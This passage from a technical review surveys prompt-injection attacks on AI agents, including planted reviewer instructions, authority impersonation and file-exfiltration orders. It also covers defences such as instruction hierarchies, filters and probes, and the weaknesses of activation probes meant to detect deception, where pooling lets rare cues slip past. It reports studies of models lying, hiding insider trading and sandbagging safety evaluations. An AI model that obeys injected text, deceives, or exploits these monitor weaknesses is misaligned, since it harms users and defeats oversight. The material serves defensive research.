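where $\lambda_t$ is the size of attention's update in layer $t$ divided by the combined size of the update and the old vectors.

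Whether collapse follows now depends on the sum of $\lambda_t$ over all layers. If the sum is finite, every token keeps a positive share of its own starting content at any depth. If it is infinite, all the shares still collapse onto the first token. The same condition separates weights of $1/t$ from weights of $1/t^2$ in the two-agent example from Hegselmann and Krause.

In untrained models that normalise before attention, each update's share of the vectors' squared length falls roughly like $1/t$, so $\lambda_t$, which is based on length rather than squared length, falls roughly like $1/\sqrt t$. The sum of the $\lambda_t$ is therefore infinite, and the theorem implies that such a model would eventually collapse. But the guaranteed rate of collapse also depends on the smallest attention weight, which can be tiny, so the theorem may guarantee collapse only at depths far beyond those of real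 models.

At ordinary depths, residual connections change the result considerably. Take 1,000 tokens and 32 layers with equal attention weights, and set $\lambda_t=0.1$ throughout.

| Token | Share in the last vector, no residual connections | Share with $\lambda_t=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | over 99.999% | 7% |
| 500th | almost 0 | 0.03% |
| 999th | almost 0 | 0.01% |
| 1,000th | almost 0 | 3% |

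The residual connection preserves some of the last token's own content, while the causal mask still gives the earliest tokens more influence. In this example, only the last token benefits from being recent. An encoding that gives recent tokens more weight, such as ALiBi, extends this advantage to the tokens just before it and produces a broader U-shaped pattern of influence.

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predictions with the measured influence of each position in models that use ALiBi. They measured influence by how strongly the probability of the predicted next token responded to small changes in each input token, averaged over 1,000 texts. In BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, the predicted ranking of positions correlated with the measured ranking at 0.91. When the theory left out residual connections, the correlation was −0.57. For the smaller MPT-7B, the two figures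 were 0.88 and −0.43. Adding a simple term for content to the theory lowered the correlation in both models, although in BLOOM it brought the overall predicted distribution closer to the measured one.

The theory leaves out the MLPs, and its results at ordinary depths use attention weights averaged over many texts. A planted sentence might receive almost no attention on average but a great deal from one head in one document. The U-shape describes the advantage a position gives before content has any effect, so a middle position makes a planted instruction less influential only if nothing in the instruction attracts attention.

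### Attention sinks as a brake

Averages over heads also don't show how many heads do almost nothing on a given text. In most large language models, many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text. Such a token, called an attention sink, receives much of a head's attention but contributes little content.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that using the first token as an attention sink protects deep models from mixing their tokens too much. If the sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of zero, the head outputs only a fifth of the average it would otherwise have taken over the remaining tokens. The residual connection then carries the old vector forward almost unchanged. The learned extra term in the softmax of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models has the same effect without using a token.

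A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. In the example examined, the apostrophe had the largest value vector of any token and the start marker had the smallest, so the head changes the current token's representation a lot after an apostrophe and hardly at all otherwise.

To test how the start marker affects mixing, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and traced the difference through Gemma 7B's layers. With the marker in place, the change had a limited effect on other tokens. Without it, the heads' attention spread more evenly and the change affected the other tokens much more.

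The result comes from a single pair of prompts, and removing the marker may also damage the model. In a small model that Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues trained with the marker always in first place, removing it eliminated the sinks but raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A change of wording might therefore spread further in Gemma without the marker partly because the model is working badly.

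Other evidence comes from comparing models without removing anything from them. If sinks limit mixing, they should be more common in models that have more layers and heads or that train on longer texts. Among models with about 120 million parameters, all trained on the same total number of tokens, sinks were almost absent after training on 128-token texts and much more common after training on longer ones. Sinks are also more common in the larger Llama 3.1 models. The sink rate below is the share of heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8, measured on the first 64 tokens of 170 texts.

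| Model | Layers | Heads | Sink rate | Heads below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% | about 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% | about 3,500 |

The last column follows from the others. The largest model has a smaller fraction of active heads than the smallest, but over six times as many in total. Some inactive heads may become active on other texts, as the apostrophe head does when its trigger appears.

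The two inputs in the Shakespeare experiment differ in only one word, so the experiment traces a rare signal using the method described at the start. It therefore shows that a sink limits both how much the rest of the text overwrites a token's content and how much that content spreads to the rest of the text. If a head gives 80% of its weight to the sink, a planted token can receive at most 20%.

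A signal can avoid this limit if it triggers a head. When a token's attention score is far enough above the sink's, the token receives most of the weight, and the head copies it at nearly full strength. We therefore expect an instruction that triggers some head to spread to other positions, and a faint cue that triggers none to stay mostly at its own. A probe there might detect the cue even if a probe at the last position could not.

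### Rival explanations of sinks

Wu and colleagues explain sinks by the shape of the mask. They call a first token a center node if it can reach all others, directly or through intermediate tokens, and their theory predicts that such tokens come to dominate. This matches two earlier observations that they cite. With a sliding window, the sink forms at the first token of the whole text rather than of each window, and with a prefix mask, all the prefix tokens become sinks. However, their theorem concerns how much of a token's content reaches other positions after many layers. A sink has a large attention weight within a single head but passes on little content, so the theorem doesn't directly predict it.

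*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) offers an explanation that does not rely on depth. In the task it studies, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing, and to output zero it has to attend to something whose value is close to zero.

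Ordinary tokens cannot serve as the target when there is no trigger. If the head gave one substantial weight at such a position, the value matrix would have to reduce that token's content to almost nothing, and the head could not then include the same content in its average when the trigger came. Only the start marker is suitable, because it has no content to include. Ran-Milo proved that any one-layer softmax model with small enough error on this task must, with high probability, give nearly all its weight to the start marker at every position without a trigger.

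For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, one head gave the marker almost no weight while others formed strong sinks. Attention that replaces softmax with ReLU, so that weights need not sum to 1, can solve the task exactly without a sink, and trained ReLU models formed no sinks.

The necessity theorem applies to texts as short as four tokens, so excessive mixing cannot be the only reason for sinks. But the theorem concerns an artificial task and doesn't explain why sinks become more common as training texts get longer. The two accounts are compatible, because in both, a sink lets a head do nothing. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that this is useful because it keeps tokens distinct through many layers, while Ran-Milo argues that doing nothing is the correct output when a head's trigger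 is absent.

If a sink serves only to let a head do nothing, giving the head another way to do nothing should make the sink disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tried this by multiplying each head's output by a gate, a set of learned numbers between 0 and 1. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%.

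The gated models also performed better. Gating lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 in models with 15 billion parameters and made training more stable in separate tests with smaller models. It raised scores by more than 10 points on RULER, a benchmark of long inputs. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the general improvement to the nonlinear step the gate adds between the value matrix and the head's output matrix, so not all of it comes from removing sinks.

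If a head uses a sink, a planted token can activate it directly by outscoring the first token. A gate depends on the attending token's vector, so the planted token could open it only by changing that vector in an earlier layer. Once the gate was open, though, the planted token would no longer have to compete with a sink for attention.

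## When one injected instruction prevails

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in a document, email or web page, and a model that reads the text treats the instruction as an order. The planted sentence in the 100,000-token report is an example. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which researchers hid instructions in their conference submissions, in white or very small type, to get better ratings from AI reviewers.

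Plain averaging would leave such an instruction with almost no effect, but in tests injections often prevail.

### How often injections succeed

In a public competition, 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, which are models that use tools, write code or operate a computer. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and the attack met criteria for concealment. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successes, about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models and depended more on a model's family and training than on its general capability.

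A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

Attacks succeed more often on other benchmarks. In *INFUSE* (2026), an average of 19.6% of attacks on agents succeeded according to an AI judge, and 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check. Attacks worked 26.3% of the time on GPT-5, 12.6% on the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on the small GPT-5-Nano. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested models that write compliance documents, reports success rates of 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Four kinds of attack each succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 at most 5% of the time, so at least one other kind must have worked much more often.

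Liu and colleagues tested attacks in long documents across four tasks: reviewing papers, screening CVs, reviewing code and summarising emails. Their most effective handwritten attack, which pretends to come from someone in authority, succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B. Without any attack, the models gave the attacker's preferred result 8% and 10% of the time. The attacker wants a favourable judgement, such as a high rating for a paper. A model may give one more readily than it would carry out a harmful action, which could explain part of the difference from the competition.

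Results also depend on how the attacks were developed. The security company Gray Swan tests models by replaying 85 recorded agent tasks from the point where an attacker could insert text. The injections were written by an AI attacker that Gray Swan trained against Claude models, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the test, advises caution in comparing the results of different models.

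### Adding harmless text

In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) tested dilution almost directly. They took 694 questions with short passages and had GPT-5.4-mini extend the passages to about 4,000 words with more text on the same topic. Passages in earlier tests of this kind typically had 100 to 300 words. The table gives the average success rate of five kinds of attack on models with no defence.

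| Model | Short passages | Long passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.5% | 73.5% |

The injections worked about as well in the long passages as in the shorter ones. But the share of correct answers to the user's question fell from 23% to 9% in the smallest model and from 39% to 30% in the largest, though it rose slightly in Qwen3-30B. The extra text therefore hurt the user's task more than the attacker's in two of the three models.

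Liu and colleagues also tested their attack on different lengths of text from the same papers. Without a defence, it succeeded on 92% of abstracts, 93% of abstracts with two more sections, and at least 98% of full papers.

They then moved the injection within the full documents:

| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| CV screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
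| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

The causal mask alone would favour instructions at the front, and a U-shaped bias would make those in the middle least effective. Neither pattern appears here. But the places differ in more than position. In a CV, for example, the front is the education section and the end is a footnote. With 100 documents per task, the only large difference between places is in code review.

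*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that when agents read from several sources, the order of reading made little difference over 1,440 tests. Which source contained the injection, and where in that source it appeared, mattered more. In coding tasks, attacks in longer files succeeded slightly less often, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

This evidence is limited because the two controlled tests of length use texts no longer than a full research paper, and neither varies length and position together. They do show that a few thousand words of harmless text offer little protection against an injected instruction.

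### How a short instruction can hold most of the weight

Softmax can explain why length matters so little. If each token of a fifteen-token instruction leads $n$ other tokens by $s$, the earlier formula for one token's weight becomes, for the whole instruction,

$$w=\frac{15e^s}{15e^s+n}.$$

With $n=100{,}000$, a lead of 6.6 gives the instruction 10% of the weight, 8.8 gives it half, and 11 gives it 90%. If the lead is large enough, a twentyfold increase in length barely reduces the instruction's weight. With a lead of 8.8, it has 99.7% of the weight among 250 other tokens and 95% among 5,000.

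The prominent agents in Golub and Jackson's groups keep their influence because others always give them weight. An injected instruction instead gets its weight from its content, if some attention head gives high scores to text that resembles an order.

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) looked for such heads by measuring how much attention the last token of the input gives to the user's original instruction. In some heads of Llama-3-8B, much of this attention shifted to the injected instruction when the data contained an attack. They call this the distraction effect, and it was larger for the kinds of attack that succeeded more often.

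To find the heads responsible, they gave the model a simple instruction and 30 harmless sentences, with and without a basic attack at the end. They kept a head if its average attention to the instruction fell by more than four times the sum of the standard deviations in the two conditions. This left 0.3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or about three of its 1,024. Their detector averages these heads' attention to the original instruction and flags the input if the average is too low.

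The detector was tested on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean input; guessing gives 0.5. The detector's AUROC was between 0.99 and 1.00 on the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark and between 0.97 and 0.99 on a dataset from the company deepset. When it used all of Llama-3's heads instead of the selected few, its AUROC on the deepset data fell from 0.986 to 0.821, because the many heads that barely react diluted the average.

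It did worse on long documents. Liu and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 23% to 43% of their clean synthetic documents, depending on the task, and missed up to 21% of the attacks. A different threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Hung and colleagues had found that attention to the instruction declines only slowly as the data gets longer, but over thousands of tokens even a slow decline could make a clean document look suspicious.

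### Testing the cause

A shift in attention does not prove that attention changed the output. Attention sinks receive large weights but contribute little to the output, and the shift could be a by-product of an earlier step that had already settled the outcome. Changing the attention and observing how the output changes gives stronger evidence.

*IterInject* (2026) describes such a test on Qwen3.5-27B, with 90 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as handling email while some tool results contain injections. The researchers raised or lowered the attention scores of the injected text by a constant in layers 31 to 47. At the strongest settings, lowering the scores changed the outcome of 10 of 28 successful attacks (36%), and raising them changed the outcome of 15 of 32 failed ones (47%), though these samples are small. Attention to the injected text therefore affects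 whether an attack succeeds, but most outcomes stayed the same, so other parts of the computation must matter too.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) changed the token vectors instead. They found a direction by taking the average difference between the internal vectors of runs where an agent followed an injection and those of runs where it resisted. In new runs, they removed any excess along that direction at chosen positions. The table shows how often attacks then succeeded in 96 AgentDojo runs.

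| Where the edit was made | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84% | 83% |
| Last token before the agent's action | 31% | 33% |
| The injected text | 28% | 30% |
| A random token | 83% | 82% |

The edits to Qwen were at layer 20. Editing the injected text at that layer affected the agent's action, so later layers were still reading from that text. Editing at the last token also affected the action, so the instruction's effect had already reached that position. This fits the account in which attention copies the signal forward while the original remains available.

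When the agent had already taken three or more steps, editing only the last token at layer 24 left the attack success rate at 84%, compared with 39% for the same edit at layer 20. Across all runs, editing the whole tool result at layer 24 reduced the rate to 32%, while editing only the last token left it at 54%. Later layers may have retrieved the instruction again from its original position, but Yu and colleagues did not identify which heads would have done so. The directions transferred poorly. For example, one learned from Slack messages had little effect on attacks through stored memory. On Llama, a fixed direction failed against attacks adapted to evade it.

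### Text that resembles an order

Models receive labels that mark where each piece of text came from, such as the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models rely more on how a text sounds than on its label. They trained probes on identical passages under different labels, so the probes could learn only what the labels do to the model's vectors. When they then labelled real user messages as tool output, the probes in four models still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

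In another test, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained an order to send out a private file. Ye and colleagues kept the order the same in 1,000 attempts but varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the order scored lowest on the probes for resembling a user's message, and 70% when it scored highest. The surrounding text might also have influenced the agent in ways unrelated to the order's apparent source, although the relationship between score and success remained when the researchers controlled for the source stated in the text.

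Yu and colleagues found that a probe could tell instructions from data with an AUROC above 0.9, even when cues such as quotation marks were misleading. This is compatible with the results on labels, because in their test the user's message made clear whether to carry out a command or summarise it, and nothing in the data imitated another source. A model can represent the distinction well in such text and still get it wrong when an attacker imitates the user.

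### Training models to rank instructions

Developers try to prevent injections by training models to prioritize the developer's standing instructions over the user's messages, and to treat text from tools and documents as information rather than as instructions to follow.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two main approaches. In preference training, the developer gives the model an input with a planted instruction and two replies, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the planted text. Training makes the first reply more likely relative to the second. The other approach marks the source of every token, for example with a learned vector for each level of the hierarchy. Query and key matrices can use this mark, so an attention head could score two identical sentences differently when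 only one comes from the user.

Preference training has worked very well on short inputs. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained this way. Liu and colleagues report that attacks against it succeeded at most 1% of the time on three short-input benchmarks, compared with 28% to 67% for a model with no defence.

But the protection weakened as the input grew. When Liu and colleagues included more of each paper, the success rate rose from 0% on abstracts to 2% with two more sections. For full papers, they report 78% in their length comparison, the same as the average over all four tasks, and 100% in a separate result for reviewing full papers. These results apply only to the 8B version, and the 70B version may do better.

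Dilution could explain this, since the trained resistance may depend on a signal that weakens in a long text. Liu and colleagues consider both dilution and position effects plausible, but their experiment can't separate the two. Ye and colleagues found a related weakness in the trusted text. The later a token came in the developer's instructions, the less its vector resembled those of system text, and inserting more system labels did not help.

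Phan and colleagues think dilution also explains why simple written warnings fail in long texts. When the prompt for Llama-3.1-70B included a reminder not to follow instructions in the data, attacks succeeded 43% of the time on short passages and 81% on long ones. In the other two models, the reminder offered little protection even on short passages, and it did not become clearly less effective on longer ones.

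Ye and colleagues argue that training mostly teaches models to recognise familiar attacks, and that attacks with new wording will keep succeeding until models reliably represent where text came from. The success of adapted attacks supports this, but the large differences between models in the competition suggest that training can still make successful attacks much rarer.

### Obeying and noticing

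The model may obey an injection, and a monitor that reads the same text may miss it. These failures can occur separately or together.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next. The probes read the model's vector at the point where its reply begins, so attention must already have carried some trace of the injection there. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on kinds of task, attack and agent instructions absent from their training data. They reached 0.99 or above on attacks that the researchers had repeatedly rewritten until they succeeded, so the agents obeyed injected instructions even though the probes could detect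 the injection from the models' vectors.

When an injected instruction prevailed, the agent's written reasoning often either never mentioned the risk or mentioned it, but the agent carried out the instruction anyway. Dong, Liu and colleagues therefore inserted a short warning at the start of the agent's reasoning when a probe detected an injection. The attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero in Qwen3.5-27B. Performance on ordinary tasks rose slightly in the first model and fell by less than three points in the second.

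Injections seem to leave a signal even in models that resist them. Probes found strong signals in the three most resistant models, where attacks succeeded only 1.6% of the time on average. In these models, the signal was most closely related to the possibility that injected text was influencing the planned reply. This is close to what a defender wants, a signal that can be recovered but that the model doesn't use.

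Detectors that run separately from the model often miss injected instructions that the model follows. On Liu and colleagues' synthetic papers, a detector based on the small language model DeBERTa missed every attack, while the undefended reviewing model followed every one. Meta's Prompt Guard missed 62% of the attacks in papers and 98% of those in emails. Several other detectors caught every attack in the papers but also flagged every clean paper.

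A filter can instead remove the instruction before the model reads it. Phan and colleagues built one that keeps only the passages most relevant to the user's question. It reduced the average success rate of ordinary attacks to below 2% in every model. Against an attacker who knew how the filter worked, the rate was 4.8% on short passages and 23.2% on long ones. Such a filter can also discard a rare but important fact that has no clear connection to the question.

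Liu and colleagues also tried splitting each document into segments and flagging the whole document if any segment looked suspicious. This takes the maximum over the segments instead of the average. With shorter segments, the detectors missed fewer attacks but raised many more false alarms, and no detector balanced the two well at any segment size.

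## Detecting a faint sign of deception from token activations

A detector that splits a document into segments has to combine the segments' scores into one decision. Similarly, a monitor that uses a probe has to combine the probe's scores for every token into one judgment of the whole reply.

### From token scores to one score

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached a simple classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and measured how well it could separate the classes there, without changing the network itself. Safety probes do the same for a yes-or-no property such as deception. If $x_j$ is token $j$'s vector at some layer, the token's score is

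$$z_j=w\cdot x_j+b,$$

where $w$ is a learned direction and $b$ a constant. Logistic regression chooses both so that the scores predict the labels of the training examples as well as possible. A simpler method sets $w$ to the average vector of the deceptive examples minus that of the honest ones. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, logistic regression was the better detector of deception and high-stakes requests, but the difference of averages was better for sycophancy.

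The monitor can then take the mean of the scores, their maximum, or the last token's score alone. Attention pooling instead learns a second direction, $q$, and gives more weight to the tokens that match it:

$$\sum_j\frac{e^{q\cdot x_j}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot x_m}}\,z_j.$$

Mean pooling adds another round of averaging to those inside the model. Because the probe is linear, averaging its scores over tokens gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so a mean-pooled linear probe is in effect one more attention head with equal weights on all tokens.

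### What each kind of pooling can detect

Suppose each token's score contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and deception raises one token's score by $s$. Averaging $n$ scores divides the signal by $n$ but the noise only by $\sqrt n$, so the mean's signal-to-noise ratio is $s/\sqrt n$.

Taking the maximum reveals the deceptive token only if its score is higher than noise alone is likely to reach. The chance that one noisy score exceeds a level $t$ is at most $\tfrac12e^{-t^2/2}$, so the expected number of such scores among $n$ is at most $\tfrac n2e^{-t^2/2}$. At $t=\sqrt{2\ln n}$, this bound equals one half. The largest noise score is seldom much higher than this level, so the deceptive token stands out once $s$ exceeds roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

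| Tokens | Signal-to-noise ratio of the mean, for $s=5$ | Level that $s$ must exceed for the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 5.3 |

Suppose $s=5$, each reply has 10,000 tokens, and we set each threshold so that 1% of honest replies exceed it. The maximum then catches about 60% of the replies that contain the deceptive token. The mean catches 1.1%, barely more than its 1% false-alarm rate.

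The mean does better than the maximum when the cue is weak but present everywhere. If deception raises all 10,000 scores by 0.05, the mean has a signal-to-noise ratio of $0.05\sqrt{10{,}000}=5$. The maximum also rises by 0.05, but it typically varies by about 0.3 between replies, so the rise is too small to detect in a single reply.

Neither method works well for a short run of moderately suspicious tokens. If ten neighbouring tokens are each raised by 1.5, the mean's signal-to-noise ratio is only 0.15, and none of the ten stands out alone. But averaging the scores in a ten-token window reduces the noise to 0.32, so a window that covers the run has a ratio of 4.7. Taking the highest average over all such windows can detect the run.

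These calculations assume independent noise, but the scores in one reply probably share some errors. Averaging does not remove shared errors, as with the thermometers on a sunny wall. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the scores would cut the mean's ratio for the spread-out cue from 5 to 0.5.

### A mean-pooled probe for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research used mean pooling in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained their probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with pairs of examples built from simple facts. The system prompt told the model to pretend to be honest in one example of each pair and deceptive in the other. Both examples had the same reply, which stopped before the fact was complete. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The blue whale is the...", which could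 still become true or false. Because the wording was the same in both examples, the probe had to use whatever the system prompt had changed in the reply's vectors.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on quite different material, in which the model concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, or played characters with an incentive to lie. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on datasets such as the insider trading and safety evaluation ones.

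A monitor also needs a threshold. Its recall is the share of deceptive replies it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the original paper reported a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method is to average the token scores within each harmless reply and set the threshold so that 1% of these averages exceed it. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the harmless replies and set the threshold so that 1% of the individual scores exceeded it. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

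If the noise had been independent, the correction would have had the opposite effect, because averages vary less than single scores and so need a lower threshold. The fall suggests that some harmless replies have high average scores. These may be short replies, which contribute few tokens when the code counts every token equally.

Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's weaknesses include errors in combining token scores and false alarms on entirely honest replies. Later work found that such probes often flagged fiction and role-play. When Natarajan and colleagues trained one with the original prompts on the smaller model Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC on a set of lies told under pressure was only 0.374, worse than guessing. Training prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697.

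### Where the mean does well

The best pooling method depends on what the monitor is looking for. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's reply could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, using examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets.

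McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways to pool. Attention pooling, the mean, and an average that gives high-scoring tokens more weight did best, with little difference between them. The last token's score consistently did poorly. The maximum, and the maximum over rolling windows, came close to the best methods only on medical data. The researchers suggest that every token of a conversation can help show whether the stakes are high, whereas in the medical data a few specific words may be enough. Relying on single words can cause false alarms. The attention probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency".

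The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the best one detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor detected 55%, using about a million times as much compute as a probe. The probes' low recall is not surprising, because an AUROC of 0.91 corresponds to a recall of about 33% at that false-positive rate if the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a more compute-intensive monitor.

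The maximum has at most a small advantage over the mean, even for errors we might expect to be local. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares pooling methods for detecting hallucinations (false statements a model makes up). On LongFact++, a test with long answers, the maximum had an AUROC of 0.783 and the mean 0.759 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-3.3-70B, both scored 0.739. A smooth version of the maximum, which also gives some weight to the other high scores, did slightly better on both models.

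### Inputs of nearly a million tokens

Pooling made far more difference when Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so its results concern misuse by users rather than deception by a model. The researchers trained most of their probes on short inputs because training on long ones took 22 times the resources. For the long tests, they combined requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

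| Pooling | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum, with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum over ten-token windows, with attention weights inside each | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean-pooled probe missed 13.7% of short attacks but nearly all the long ones, as the calculation for a single deceptive token suggests. Attention pooling failed because of the dispersion described earlier. A lead of 6.9 gives one token 91% of the weight among 100 tokens, but only 0.1% among 900,000. Training on long inputs fixed the problem, so attention pooling can work at that length if the probe learns a large enough lead.

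Taking the maximum tends to produce the opposite error, false alarms, because more tokens give noise more chances to exceed the threshold. In the model with independent noise, a threshold of 4.75 gives false alarms on 1% of 10,000-token inputs but on about 60% of 900,000-token ones. Raising it to 5.6 would bring the rate for the longer inputs down to 1%. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds using short inputs, so they could not correct for this. The error rate depends on more than the use of the maximum, though, since another probe that used it flagged only 7.8% of the harmless long inputs.

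Kramár and colleagues selected the windowed probe for further work, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. No method was best on every test. For example, the windowed probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns. The maximum of a moving average missed 5% of them, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. Using the probe and passing 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though the error bars were wide.

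Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar compromise for monitoring a reply while the model is still writing it. During training, the probe averages scores over a sliding window, and the training objective gives more weight to the positions with the highest harm scores. In use, a moving average replaces the window, so the monitor needs to store only one number between tokens.

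### Whether deception is a rare signal

The training pairs of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the cue for deception often isn't limited to a few tokens, so the long-input results may not apply to it directly. The two replies in a pair contain the same words, so their vectors can differ only because attention has carried information forward from the system prompt. A signal that began in a word or two of the prompt therefore reached the reply's tokens, where the probe could read it.

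Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the choice of tokens affects a probe's performance. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different system prompts, facts, layers and sets of tokens. Some probes used only the first five or ten tokens of the reply, others almost all of them, and others only template tokens. The choice of tokens explained 0.6% of the variation in performance, the choice among three layers explained 2.7%, and the system prompt explained 70.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the shares were 0.3% for tokens, 5.8% for layers and 71.0% for the system prompt.

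The choice of tokens would probably matter more if the cue were limited to one part of the reply. In the test data, the model usually had its reason or instruction to lie before the reply began, which made a widespread cue more likely. The result is weaker evidence about a long, otherwise honest reply that contains one lie.

The cue can be concentrated in very few places before the reply starts. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) traced how a model told to lie produces the first word of its lie. Template tokens between the question and the reply collected information about the question's subject at around layer 10, and from words such as "lie" at layers 11 and 12. The combined information then moved to the last token at around layer 13. Blocking these attention paths disrupted the lying, and the paper did not find the same pattern when the model was told to be truthful.

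Template tokens can therefore hold much of the relevant information, even though their text is the same whether or not the model lies. In Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes data, by contrast, they only diluted the average.

A model can also decide to deceive partway through its reasoning. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, built five situations in which deception is advantageous but nobody asks for it, such as selling a used car with hidden defects. They stopped four models' written reasoning after selected sentences, generated 50 continuations from each point and counted how many ended in deception. The probability of deception often stayed level for many sentences and then jumped. Between 16.0% and 58.2% of the deceptive traces, depending on the model, contained a sentence that raised it by more than 30 percentage points. On average, the first such sentence came 57%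 to 67% of the way through the trace.

People could recognise these moments. The majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases when the excerpt ended just before the decisive sentence, and in 78.7% when it included that sentence.

These measurements estimate what the model is likely to do next, so they don't show how many tokens carry a readable cue. If the cue appears at the decisive sentence and persists, a mean over the whole trace is weaker but still useful. Suppose the decision comes after 600 of 1,000 tokens and raises every later score by 0.2. If the noise is independent with standard deviation 1, the mean has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5, compared with 6.3 if the cue had been present from the start. If only the decisive sentence carries the cue, a window or a maximum would work better. Many deceptive traces have no sharp jump, which suggests that no single rule will suit every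 model.

Rare cues are most likely to occur in long agent runs, since one deceptive message may follow hours of honest work. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes probes designed to detect false statements, concealment and evasive answers in such runs. Each probe scores every token of the agent's messages and takes the highest score as the score for the whole run.

### Asking the model a question

A monitor can also use the model's own attention heads for pooling. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) added a question after each of an agent's actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared the probe's scores when the supplied answer was "Yes" and when it was "No". The question specifies what the heads should retrieve, and their output appears at a known position.

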